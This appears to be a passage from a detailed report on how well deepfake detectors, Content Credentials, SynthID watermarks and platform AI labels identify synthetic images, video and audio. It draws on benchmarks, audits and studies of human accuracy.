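The comparisons of published classifiers leave out the detection services that companies sell. The most informative test of these services is *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Its dataset contains 1,975 images, 45 hours of video and 56.5 hours of audio from 88 websites. Most came from people who had submitted suspicious media to TrueMedia.org, a non-profit detection service that journalists and fact-checkers used, and some came from posts that X's Community Notes had flagged. The researchers removed images and videos without realistic faces, and counted both AI-edited and wholly synthetic media as fake.

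Seven suppliers, including Hive, Reality Defender and Sensity AI, provided 22 models without seeing the test data. The researchers did not reveal which supplier achieved which score. The table shows the best commercial model for each medium. The false positive rates are estimates based on the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Medium | Accuracy | AUC | True positive rate | Precision | False positive rate |
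|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 82% | 0.90 | 71% | 99% | about 1% |
| Video | 78% | 0.79 | 77% | 77% | about 21% |
| Audio | 89% | 0.93 | 84% | 89% | about 7% |

The image detector missed 29% of the fakes but rarely flagged a genuine picture as fake. The video detector caught slightly more fakes but flagged about one in five genuine videos, so it would be a much riskier basis for a takedown. Three open-source image classifiers had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.56 on the same collection, although they scored at least 0.94 on the datasets their developers used.

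Audio appears to be the easiest medium to classify, probably partly because of how the recordings were labelled. When sources couldn't settle whether a recording was fake, the researchers labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial audio detectors flagged it. The recordings labelled fake are therefore skewed towards ones that such detectors can recognise.

Video and audio also cause problems that still images don't. Open-source video models were 31% less accurate on clips that mixed real and manipulated faces, probably because most of them assume that a whole video is either real or fake. Clips with changes outside the face, such as an altered object or place, remained difficult even after fine-tuning. In audio, deepfake makers commonly add background music, which is easy to do. It reduced the accuracy of fine-tuned models by 18% and increased the rate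 of missed fakes by 26%. Accuracy was 7% lower on non-English recordings.

All of these commercial results date from December 2024, before many current generators existed, and the suppliers have had two years to improve their products. The Deepfake-Eval-2024 scores are therefore better evidence of how the media differ than of what a platform could buy today. The collection is also harder to classify than a normal feed, because people had found most of the items suspicious enough to submit. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites later audits of commercial tools on political deepfakes and blinded tests of public detection sites as further evidence of a gap between laboratory and real-world performance.

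### Retraining on platform images

Developers can reply that many of these tests are unfair, because a large platform wouldn't run a 2020 classifier unchanged or train one only on images of cars, cats, chairs and horses. It would train it on recent images from its own service, as Meta does.

In *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, Konstantinidou, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026) assembled ITW-SM, a test set of 10,000 authentic and synthetic images from Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X, with the compression and range of sizes typical of those services. They trained several classifiers on different data while keeping the rest of each design fixed. One training set had 400,000 images, half of them from latent diffusion models. A larger set added 1.2 million images and drew on TWIGMA, a collection of AI-generated pictures posted on Twitter. The table shows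 the AUC for each version on ITW-SM and on Chameleon, whose synthetic images come from AI art communities.

| Classifier | ITW-SM, smaller set | ITW-SM, with TWIGMA | Chameleon, smaller set | Chameleon, with TWIGMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RINE | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| SPAI | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| DMID | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| NPR | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

Altering RINE's training images with effects such as compression and noise also raised its AUC on ITW-SM from 0.94 to 0.98. Having it examine the most textured parts of each picture instead of the centre raised the AUC from 0.95 to 0.98. Across several classifiers, the full set of changes raised the average AUC by 26.87%. But extra data did not always help. A mixed training set of intermediate size gave NPR an AUC of 0.44 on ITW-SM, worse than guessing.

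An AUC of 0.98 on social media images is a strong result, and it shows that the failures in AIGIBench are not inevitable. But it may slightly overstate how well the classifiers work, because some of the training and test images came from the same platform, Twitter (now X). ITW-SM's authentic images also came from verified accounts, while its synthetic ones came from social media users in general, so the two groups may differ in resolution or polish. The lower scores on Chameleon suggest that some of the gain depends on where the images come from.

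Results from other collections also support the reply. Training on Lee and colleagues' curated set gave low error rates of both kinds on recent photographs. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) retrained the frozen-encoder classifier that Chandra and colleagues had fine-tuned on Deepfake-Eval-2024. Chandra and colleagues' version labelled every image as fake and scored 63%. With better training settings, the same design reached 81%, one point below the best commercial detector. So a poor test score is sometimes due to poor training rather than a limit of the method.

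MIRAGE provides the clearest evidence that classifiers can be less accurate on unfamiliar platforms, because Xia and colleagues tested their model, MIRAGE-R1, on a platform that had supplied none of its training data. On images from familiar sources, the model was 97.3% accurate and caught 98.4% of the synthetic ones. On the unfamiliar platform, it was 78.5% accurate and caught 59.9% of them. The published figures imply that it flagged only about 2% of authentic images there, so nearly all of the drop in accuracy came from missed fakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no retraining, did better on that platform. It was 82.3% accurate and caught 66.0% of the synthetic images.

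Both models probably had an easier task than they would in a real feed. Three trained annotators judged each image from that platform, and the researchers kept only the images that all three labeled the same way as the platform, which excluded any fake that fooled even one annotator.

In REALIS, retrained classifiers generalised well to new generators but less well to difficult images. Their average AUC was 0.87 on held-out generators in the validation set, slightly above the 0.86 on generators they had trained on. They also did fairly well on Imagen 4 Ultra, with an AUC of 0.83, although off-the-shelf classifiers in Ren and colleagues' comparison had recognised only 19% of images from Imagen 4. These figures measure different things, but they suggest that a generator can be hard to detect because it is missing from the training data rather than because its images lack detectable traces.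 The average AUC fell to 0.75 on unprocessed images from the open-source generators in REALIS-Expert.

Retrained classifiers also need a suitable threshold. At 0.5, those in REALIS caught 44.7% of the unprocessed synthetic images in the Expert set and flagged 16% of the authentic ones on average, but results varied widely between classifiers. LASTED flagged fewer than 0.05% of the authentic images but caught only 12% of the synthetic ones, even though its AUC was 0.81. Effort flagged 59% of the authentic images. A platform could lower LASTED's threshold or raise Effort's, but changing the threshold would help little with heavily processed images. On those, even the best retrained classifier scored the authentic image as more likely to be synthetic in about a quarter of authentic-synthetic pairs.

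## What can signed metadata and watermarks prove?

A classifier has to infer a file's origin from its contents. Provenance signals can give a platform more direct evidence, because the camera, editing program or image generator records the origin when it makes the file. The platform still has to establish who made the record and whether it belongs to that file, and Content Credentials use cryptography for both. A watermark holds much less information but can survive when someone strips the file's metadata.

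### How a Content Credential works

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports Content Credentials. The camera writes a record called a manifest, which consists of assertions, a claim and a signature (C2PA, 2025). The assertions are statements about the picture, and every manifest must contain at least two. One lists actions such as "created" or "edited", and C2PA provides a field to identify any action by an AI system. The other, called the hard binding, ties the manifest to one particular file.

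To make the hard binding, the camera puts the picture through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length. With the SHA2-256 function the number has 256 bits, so there are 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) possible values. Altering a single pixel gives an unrelated value, and nobody can feasibly construct a second picture with the same one. The claim then collects the hashes of all the assertions, and the camera signs it:

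h = H(picture)

c = the claim, containing H(a₁), H(a₂), …, where one of the assertions contains h

s = Sign(private key, c)

Only the holder of the private key can produce the signature s, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. If a forger paints a shark into the floodwater, the picture's hash is no longer h. If the forger writes the new hash into the assertion, the assertion no longer matches the claim. If the forger changes the claim as well, the signature check fails.

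The forger could instead sign the altered picture with a new key, and it would pass all these checks. The manifest therefore includes a certificate, in which a certificate authority links the public key to a signer. Software that checks the picture looks for that authority on C2PA's Trust List. Web browsers use the same type of certificate to identify websites, but C2PA keeps its own list, which is open to authorities that meet its requirements. The certificate also records how well the camera or program protects its signing key and the data it signs.

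Certificates expire, so a signer can add a time-stamp from another trusted authority. This shows that the picture and its manifest existed at that moment, while the certificate was still valid. If the camera has no internet connection, someone can add the time-stamp later, as long as the certificate has not expired. The time-stamp gives only the latest possible date for the photograph, because a file may be years old when someone signs it.

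If the photographer crops the picture in a compatible editing program, the program checks the camera's manifest, stores it in the cropped file, and signs a new manifest that records the crop and the new file's hash. Each further edit adds another manifest, so a viewer can follow the history back to the camera. But the file normally includes the earlier manifests without the earlier pictures, so the viewer cannot recompute the original's hash and has to trust the program that checked it. The history can also have gaps. If the photographer crops the picture in an incompatible app, the hash stops matching. If they then open it in a compatible program, the next signer implicitly vouches for a change that nobody recorded.

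### What a valid credential shows

A valid credential on the flood picture shows that the holder of a trusted key signed a set of statements, and that nobody has changed the file or the statements since. It does not show that the statements are true. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, makes the signer's identity the basis for trusting them. The signer is usually a product, such as a camera or an editing program, so a viewer may learn which company's device made the picture without learning who held it.

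The credential does not show that the scene was spontaneous or that the caption is accurate. A film crew may have flooded the street, and a user may post the picture under the name of another city. But a credential can expose some false captions. If someone passed off an old photograph of earthquake rubble as Haifa in June 2025, a credential with the capture date could show viewers that the picture was older than the war.

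A camera also signs whatever is in front of its lens. Someone can photograph a synthetic image on a monitor, and the result is a genuine, unaltered photograph of that monitor. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* checks that the subject was three-dimensional and not a flat image on a screen. As of December 2026, Sony's system supports only still images. No depth check would catch a scene staged with hired actors.

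### How software adds and reads a watermark

SynthID, Google's watermark, adds its signal after a generator has finished a picture, so the same system can mark the output of any model. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) report in *SynthID-Image* that Google had already used it on more than ten billion images and video frames. They describe two neural networks, an encoder that makes slight changes throughout a picture and a decoder that scores how likely a picture is to contain the mark.

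During training, a program also applies a random alteration τ, such as a crop or JPEG compression, and adjusts both networks to minimise the average penalty

E[ ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1) ], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε.

The first term penalises a missed mark in an altered, watermarked picture, and the second penalises a false detection in an unmarked picture. The condition limits the visible difference d between the original and the marked version to a small amount ε. A larger ε would make the mark easier to detect after heavy editing, but people would be more likely to notice it. Standard measures of visual difference did not capture flaws that were obvious to people, so the researchers relied heavily on human raters to judge whether the mark was invisible.

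The decoder's score needs a threshold. Gowal and colleagues recommend setting it with a calibration set, a collection of n pictures that they know to be unmarked. For each new picture, the system computes

p = (1 + the number of calibration pictures that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

If four of 9,999 unmarked calibration pictures score at least as high as the new upload, p is (4 + 1)/(9,999 + 1), or 0.0005. A rule that reports a watermark whenever p is 0.001 or less will wrongly flag at most 0.1% of unmarked pictures, as long as the calibration pictures resemble the ones people upload. A similar calculation with marked pictures limits missed watermarks. The system can control both kinds of error together if it may give no verdict on uncertain pictures.

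A watermark can also carry a short message, or payload, such as a code identifying the company whose generator made the picture. SynthID-O, a version that Google offers to partners, holds 136 bits in a 512-by-512-pixel picture.

### SynthID's measured accuracy

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, using 30 kinds of alteration, including rotation, noise, colour filters, text overlays and compression. In one round they chose the strength of each alteration at random from a set range, and in the other they used its most severe setting. They fixed one threshold for each watermark so that its false positive rate averaged 0.1% at the severe settings. The table gives the true positive rates for SynthID-O and two watermarks that Meta has released, WAM and VideoSeal 1.0.

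| Alterations | SynthID-O | WAM | VideoSeal 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, random strength | 99.98% | 90.6% | 88.8% |
| All, most severe | 99.72% | 83.4% | 76.8% |
| Spatial changes, most severe | 99.97% | 76.0% | 51.7% |
| Several changes combined, most severe | 98.06% | 56.0% | 31.2% |

These figures are far better than most classifiers achieve on altered images. SAFE, for example, missed nearly all reshared fakes. Classifiers like it depend on traces that generators leave by accident, whereas Google trained SynthID's encoder to produce a signal that survives ordinary editing.

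However, Google's own researchers ran the tests, and they used the partner version instead of the one on Google's services, and photographs instead of generated pictures. Logos, pixel art and images with large areas of uniform colour are harder to mark invisibly, and the developers may choose to leave some unmarked. "Most severe" refers to the strongest setting of an everyday edit, so the 99.72% does not cover deliberate attempts to remove the mark. An outside test on generated pictures that users had reshared through real platforms would be better evidence.

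Reading the payload is harder than detecting the mark. With several severe changes combined, the decoder read 89.5% of SynthID-O's bits correctly, which leaves about 14 of the 136 wrong. The test used no error correction, so a company would have to encode the information redundantly before it could reliably identify the source of a heavily edited picture.

The test pictures were genuine photographs, so the decoder was correctly finding watermarks in authentic scenes. A SynthID mark shows that a picture has been through software that applies SynthID. It is evidence of AI generation only while companies reserve the mark for AI output. If they also mark the output of AI editing tools, a lightly retouched photograph may trigger the same result as a fully AI-generated one.

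Most outsiders could not run such a check for two years after SynthID launched in August 2023, and in October 2025 Google still limited its verification service to trusted testers. A year later, Google made the SynthID Detector generally available worldwide, with support for English, according to ケータイ Watch's *グーグル、AIコンテンツ識別ツール「SynthID Detector」一般提供* (2026).

### Matching a picture to a stored fingerprint

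A company can store a fingerprint of each picture its generator produces in a database. A fingerprint is a short list of numbers that describes how a picture looks, and it changes little when someone compresses or resizes the picture. To check an upload, software computes the upload's fingerprint and searches the database for close matches. A cryptographic hash cannot help a platform recognise a compressed copy, because any change to the file produces a different hash.

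C2PA uses both fingerprints and watermarks to restore lost metadata. Suppose a messaging app compresses the flood picture and strips its manifest. Software can look up the picture's fingerprint, or read an identifier from its watermark, and retrieve the manifest from cloud storage if someone stored a copy there. The recovered manifest describes the original file, so its hash will not match the compressed copy, and the viewer has to rely on the approximate match. The version with the shark might also match, so a platform that displayed the recovered manifest without the original picture could present the edited version as authentic.

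Fingerprint searches tend to produce false matches, whereas watermark decoders are more prone to misses, as Gowal and colleagues note. False matches also become more common as the database grows. If each comparison had an independent chance q of a false match, a search through N stored fingerprints would produce at least one with probability

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

Suppose an unrelated picture has a one-in-a-billion chance of matching each stored fingerprint, independently of the others. Its chance of matching at least one is then about 1% with 10 million stored pictures and 63% with a billion. Storage also costs money, so a company may keep fingerprints only for a limited period. Gowal and colleagues suggest combining watermarks with fingerprints, for example by accepting a watermark only if the picture also matches a stored fingerprint, which makes a forged watermark less useful.

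### Why a missing signal says little

A detected SynthID watermark is strong evidence that AI was involved, because a properly configured decoder rarely finds a watermark in an unmarked photograph. A valid credential in which a company states that its product generated the file is also strong evidence, because the company has little reason to sign a false claim.

A negative result is much weaker evidence, because many generators add no signal and a SynthID decoder cannot read another company's watermark. Suppose 40% of the synthetic pictures on a platform came from generators that use SynthID. A decoder that caught 99.72% of those would still find only about 40% of all synthetic pictures on the platform. Adding SynthID to another large generator could raise that share far more than improving the decoder could. People who want to deceive can also choose a generator that leaves no mark, so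 deceptive pictures, which matter most to a platform, may be the least likely to carry one.

Missing camera credentials are similarly uninformative, since the photographer may have used an older phone. Asked whether people should distrust media without credentials, C2PA answers "Maybe" and advises against judging any item on that basis alone. Google Messages began showing Content Credentials on Android in 2026. Sood (2026) explains in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* that the app displays the history of a photo, video or audio file if there is one, but does not indicate whether the item is real.

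### When a trusted camera signs a fake

Credentials are most useful for authentic media if the record begins in the camera. Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III through a firmware update, and owners could request a certificate through the company's cloud service. In September 2025 the photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw in the feature. He used it to obtain a valid Nikon credential for an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

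Nikon paused the service and announced that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. This affected honest photographers as well as forgers. C2PA allows a narrower revocation that covers only some of a certificate's signatures, based on their time-stamps, but this helps only if the company knows when the forgeries began.

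Revocation also depends on other organisations' software checking for it. Some checking sites went on accepting the falsified Nikon pictures, according to heise online's *Photo news*. A platform that checks signatures but not revocations could keep presenting such a picture as a photograph long after the manufacturer revoked the certificate.

Google's Pixel camera app is more secure and holds C2PA's highest security rating, but it failed too. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, August 2026) includes an AI-generated image with a valid credential from the app. In both cases, the trusted device signed something that its sensor never captured. Nobody broke the hash or the signature, and the files had not changed since signing.

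Apple (2026) argues that C2PA systems are vulnerable because they sign a picture only after the phone's software has processed it, and because viewers cannot see a failure at any later point in the editing chain. The second criticism has some merit, since viewers usually cannot recheck earlier versions of an edited picture. Apple's alternative, Reference Image, is an optional camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, which it announced in September 2026.

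In Apple's Reference Image mode, the image sensor signs the raw pixel values before they reach the operating system. According to Sam Gregory of the human rights group WITNESS, each sensor generates its own key in the factory and never releases the private half (Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*). A separate security chip signs details from elsewhere in the phone, such as the zoom setting. The signed pixels and details form a "digital negative", which needs processing before anyone can view it properly. If the photographer chooses to develop it, the phone sends it to Apple's servers, which check the signatures, apply the minimum processing and sign the finished picture.

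The photographer also keeps the ordinary version, with any enhancements or edits. Anything they erased from it remains visible in the reference image. A similar pair would help the birdwatcher with the zoomed heron, because others could compare the enhanced feathers with what the sensor recorded.

Apple's system gives both an earliest and a latest capture time for a photograph. The phone collects a signed time-stamp every 15 minutes on average and requests another after each shot. If the time-stamps before and after a photograph are 14:00 and 14:09, the sensor captured it between those times. If the phone had been offline for two days, the window would be much wider.

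Apple can also respond to forgeries by revoking a single photograph or every photograph from one sensor, according to passages of its paper quoted in *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026). It supports the cryptographic check with a probabilistic classifier, a private AI model on its servers that looks for pictures whose raw data does not fit the physical behaviour of Apple's sensors.

Photographed screens remain an open problem. Gregory points out that Apple's paper does not specify whether its fraud analysis looks for them. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised the same objection and noted that the anonymity promise depends on Apple's cloud. The user must also switch the mode on before taking the picture. A reporter on assignment may remember to do that, but a passer-by who sees an explosion probably won't. The Pixel 10's camera app,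 by contrast, attaches credentials to every photograph automatically.

### Objections about privacy and exclusion

A record that helps viewers trust a picture can also help a government or employer find the person who made it. WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* describes seven hypothetical cases of this danger. In one, which Masnick (2026) quotes at length, a documentary filmmaker installs software that supports Content Credentials because her distributors require it. By default, the software adds her account details to each file she exports, and the setting to turn this off is in an advanced menu she has never opened. When she tries to anonymously send a press freedom group a clip of managers confronting workers, the file includes her name.

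Leaving a photographer's name out of the metadata may not protect their privacy, because someone who collected their published files could combine the dates, locations and device identifiers to map months of their movements. WITNESS also warns that checking a credential can create a record of who viewed the picture, and that a government could require journalists to register their identity before publishing. The C2PA standard could support such a law without changes.

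C2PA replies that its core specification does not cover human identity. People can add a name through a separate extension, and compatible software can redact information from a manifest. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) describes ways to sign under a pseudonym or anonymously. In one example, a photographer who documents human rights abuses wants to prove an affiliation with a news agency, but the agency prefers not to know who took the picture, so that no court or government can force it to reveal the name. Apple's system signs every finished reference image with its own key, which is meant to prevent outsiders from telling whether two pictures came from the same phone.

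These replies show that a camera can prove a picture's origin without naming the photographer. They help the filmmaker less, because the problem in that case was a default setting, and a government could still make an optional field compulsory. WITNESS supports provenance tools but wants them to be safer. Gregory and his colleagues began building their own capture tools about fifteen years ago, in response to claims that real footage from Syria and elsewhere was fake.

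The objection about exclusion concerns people who cannot or will not use the technology. Reference Image requires a new iPhone Pro. Stout's *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* reports that Sony has opened its service to individual photographers, but they need a compatible camera and a paid licence. C2PA responds that its specifications are royalty-free, which lowers the cost for developers but does little for a witness with an old phone. It also says that it does not intend to create a system in which media without credentials is always less trusted.

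Platforms largely determine what happens to that witness. WITNESS's *Harms modelling in the C2PA*, an early assessment of the standard, lists as a possible harm that people will have to use the technology to take part in public life, and gives algorithmic ranking as an example. If a platform promoted posts with camera credentials, a genuine video from an old phone could lose viewers to a signed one, even though C2PA advises against drawing conclusions from a missing credential.

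## How often do provenance signals reach the viewer?

A credential or watermark helps viewers only if the platform reads it and shows them a label. Auditors measure how often that happens by making pictures and videos with popular AI tools, posting them and counting the labels. Platforms labelled about a third of the test posts in the first large audit, in October 2025, and about three-fifths in a different test in September 2026.

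### Three audits

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran the first audit over three weeks and published it as *Tech platforms promised to label AI content. They're not delivering.* Its reporters made 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest labelled the highest share, at 55%. TikTok labelled material from its own in-app tool but no other AI videos, while Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own generators. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and told Indicator that labelling was a work in progress.

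Indicator's second audit, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* (March 2026), used more than 200 new images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of the items they received, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved since October.

The most recent audit covers more generators but far fewer files. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) used ten AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. On 21 September 2026 they uploaded all 17 to Instagram, TikTok and X. They also uploaded eight of the videos to YouTube Shorts, the only ones YouTube would accept. After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%).

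| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |
| TikTok | about a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | about half | 63% (5 of 8) |

The two columns come from different sets of files, so the table alone does not prove that any platform improved. But Instagram labelled all five September files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies in Indicator's test. A change that large probably reflects new software. TikTok labelled three of those five and missed both of OpenAI's. YouTube's figure is based on so few videos that one more label would have raised it to 75%.

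### Where the label gets lost

A viewer sees a label only if the generator marks the file, the mark is in a form the platform looks for, the mark survives the upload, the platform acts on it, and the label is somewhere the viewer will notice. If each step worked independently 90% of the time, viewers would see labels on 0.9⁵, or 59%, of posts. Real failures are less random, because one gap in a platform's software can affect every file from a particular company.

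Some generators add nothing that software can easily read. In the September test, both files from the generator Luma had a visible logo but no machine-readable signal. The other 15 files all had a machine-readable signal, so the lack of one explains only a few of the 23 unlabelled uploads.

Mismatched standards explain more, at least in the March audit. IPTC (2026) analysed those results and found that all three companies used its Digital Source Type codes to label pictures as AI-made, but stored the codes in different places. Meta AI wrote the code into the file's ordinary photo metadata. OpenAI and Google put it inside a signed C2PA manifest, but followed different versions of the C2PA specification.

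Each platform looked in only some of these places. Instagram apparently checked the ordinary metadata and ignored C2PA. LinkedIn did the reverse, so it labelled everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta. Pinterest checked both but could not interpret Google's more complex C2PA entries, so it missed Google's files. If each company's tools supplied about a third of the posts, missing one company's files would produce the 67% that both LinkedIn and Pinterest scored.

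IPTC recommends that every generator write the code in both places, which would help platforms that read only one. This would not have fixed all of Instagram's misses. If about 35 of the 105 images tested there came from Meta AI, Instagram missed more than half of the images whose metadata it could read. The mismatch had eased by September, when Instagram labelled the files from Google and OpenAI, and TikTok labelled a Meta AI image whose only mark was the IPTC code, which TikTok had not recognised in March.

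A mark can also disappear between the generator and the platform. Indicator found that the device used to upload a post affected whether it received a label, possibly because some apps save a new copy of the file without its metadata. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) warns that metadata can disappear during uploads and downloads.

Platforms themselves remove some provenance signals. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own test posts, most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still detect. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file. So if someone saves a labelled clip from Instagram and posts it on X, X may receive a file with no metadata, even though Instagram had already identified the clip as synthetic.

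A mark can also arrive intact without producing a label. Both September test files from Adobe, which helped develop C2PA, had valid Content Credentials, but X labelled neither. TikTok, which says it reads C2PA metadata, labelled the video but not the image. Andy Parsons, who oversees content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it internally without showing it to users. An auditor who sees no label therefore cannot tell whether the platform missed the signal or chose not to display it.

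The last obstacle is where platforms put the label. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video to eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that it was AI-generated, and viewers had to open the description to see the notice, according to a copy of the report in the AI Incident Database. YouTube has since made its labels more prominent. In 10,722 public posts from August 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 82% of the AI labels on YouTube and 60% of those on Instagram were directly visible. The rest appeared only in the post's description, one or two taps away. TikTok and X showed every label on the post itself.

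### Labels without an embedded signal

Platforms can avoid several of these failures by inspecting the picture as well as its metadata. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of 40 platforms' policies, found nine that described looking for embedded signals. Pinterest also described classifiers for images with no obvious markers.

YouTube began using a similar approach in May 2026. It automatically labels a video if the uploader does not say whether it uses AI and YouTube's systems detect significant photorealistic use. For realistic content, YouTube also moved the label from the description to a line below the player on long videos and an overlay on Shorts. Videos that are animated, unrealistic or only slightly altered still have the notice in the expanded description.

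Rijsbosch and colleagues found that the share of YouTube videos with labels rose sharply among those uploaded from July 2026 onwards. This may reflect the new system, but creators may also have declared AI use more often or posted more AI videos. The Luma files contained no standard machine-readable signal, yet YouTube labelled the video and Instagram labelled the image. Both platforms may have recognised something in the pictures themselves, perhaps the visible logo.

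A creator who thinks YouTube's system has mislabeled a video can change the disclosure, but the label is permanent if the video came from YouTube's own AI tools or has C2PA metadata stating that AI generated all of it. Letting creators correct labels is sensible given the error rates of classifiers, and it gives an honest filmmaker a quick remedy. But someone posting fake war footage can also strip the metadata, wait for the automatic label and then remove it, unless YouTube checks the change.

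### How many files have a mark

By May 2026, Google had added its SynthID watermark to over 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio, according to *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026). An earlier Google announcement, *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, had put the total at over 20 billion items. Many of these files may never have reached a social media platform. Nobody has a comparable count of unmarked synthetic media, so the totals show rapid adoption but not what share of synthetic posts have a watermark.

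Other companies have adopted SynthID. OpenAI added it to images in May 2026 and to supported audio in July. When Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public on 6 October, the site listed four companies whose media it could recognise: Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the site's warning that "This is not a general AI detector". Even a file from one of these companies will test negative if it predates the company's use of SynthID.

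The public site is of little use to a platform, because its terms ban bulk checking by software. People make about a million verification requests a day through Google's tools, but each depends on someone deciding to check a file. To screen every upload for SynthID, a platform would need separate access to the decoder. OpenAI has offered developers automated access to its verification tool since July, which could help platforms screen media from OpenAI.

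Watermarks from different companies can also require different detectors. EBU Spotlight (2026), a verification service of the European Broadcasting Union, reports that Meta has its own watermark, Content Seal, and a detector for it. TikTok began adding an invisible watermark that, according to TikTok (2025), only it can read. A journalist checking an unfamiliar picture may therefore have to try several companies' detectors.

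Some of these detectors miss their own company's output. In August 2026 Indicator and WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies with AI generators. New laws in California and the European Union require many of these companies to provide one. Indicator and WITNESS found none for seven companies. Among the other six, only one detector recognised every test image from its own company's generator. EBU Spotlight also cites a Reuters test in July in which Meta's detector failed to identify some Meta images after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal.

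Platforms publish less about labels than generators do about watermarks. TikTok reported 1.3 billion labelled videos in November 2025, and C2PA (2026) put the total at over 3 billion pieces of content by July. Those totals count content labelled through Content Credentials, watermarks and creators' declarations together, so they do not show how often a provenance signal led to the label. In the August collection, creators had added 37% of TikTok's AI labels and 42% of Instagram's.

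Outsiders cannot use the European Union's public database of moderation decisions to fill in the missing figures. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that the database has no filter for labelling decisions on any of the four platforms they studied. Instagram tagged 9.31% of its entries between January 2025 and September 2026 as concerning synthetic media, but nearly all of those entries recorded a removal or a reduction in reach.

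### Posts from people who may want to deceive

The upload audits test the easiest case, because the auditors used well-known generators, most of which mark their output, and did not try to remove the marks. People who want to deceive can avoid or remove marks, so a platform that scored 100% in these audits could still miss most deceptive synthetic posts. The audits also included no authentic photographs, so they don't measure the false positive rate, and a platform that labelled every upload would have passed.

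Sampling other people's posts measures the problem more directly. In 2025 the research group AI Forensics examined top search results and found labels on about half of TikTok posts with synthetic images and 23% of those on Instagram, although the Instagram figure came from only 13 posts. Many of the TikTok disclosures were in long lists of hashtags, where viewers could easily miss them.

Rijsbosch and colleagues randomly sampled 500 posts from their August collection, 400 of which they had found with search terms such as "war", "explosion" and "politician". Among those 400, they identified 43 deepfakes, using the European Commission's guidelines to decide which generated or altered posts could pass as genuine. Only 14 of the 43, or 33%, had a platform AI label. The labelling rate was much higher for posts found with terms such as "madewithai", perhaps because people who use those terms are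 more willing to declare AI use or leave the metadata in place. Where view counts were available, the deepfakes in the full sample had a median of 160,000 views.

The researchers counted a post as generated or manipulated only if they could see clear signs of it, so their sample probably leaves out the most convincing fakes. If platforms also struggle to detect those, the true labelling rate is below 33%. But five posts that the researchers classed as unclear or as showing no signs of AI had a platform's AI label. The platform may have found a signal that three experienced annotators could not see, the creator may have disclosed the use of AI, or the label may have been wrong.

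## How well can people tell real images from generated ones?

Auditors who look for unlabelled synthetic posts rely on their own eyes, as ordinary viewers do, and in most experiments people are bad at telling real media from synthetic media. *As good as chance*, a meta-analysis of 56 papers with 86,155 participants, puts average accuracy at 55.5% for all media and 53.2% for images. The confidence interval for images runs from 42% to 65%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. In *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) pooled 36 studies of still faces and found an average accuracy of 56.1%, which they report as better than chance. The two estimates are nearly the same, and a viewer who is right 56% of the time is little help to a platform, whether or not that is better than chance.

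These averages combine very different results. People were about 54% accurate in some experiments and 85% in others, mainly because the researchers chose the pictures differently, used different generators and tested different people.

### Why results range from chance to 85%

Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, asked visitors to a website to judge 20 pictures of men and women as real or AI-generated. The 165 users averaged 54% accuracy, and accuracy on individual pictures ranged from 26% to 87%. He had run each prompt several times in Midjourney v7 and kept the most realistic results, reasoning that people who share AI portraits also choose their best attempts. This selection is a reasonable model of someone who wants to deceive, but it makes the test harder than one with typical output.

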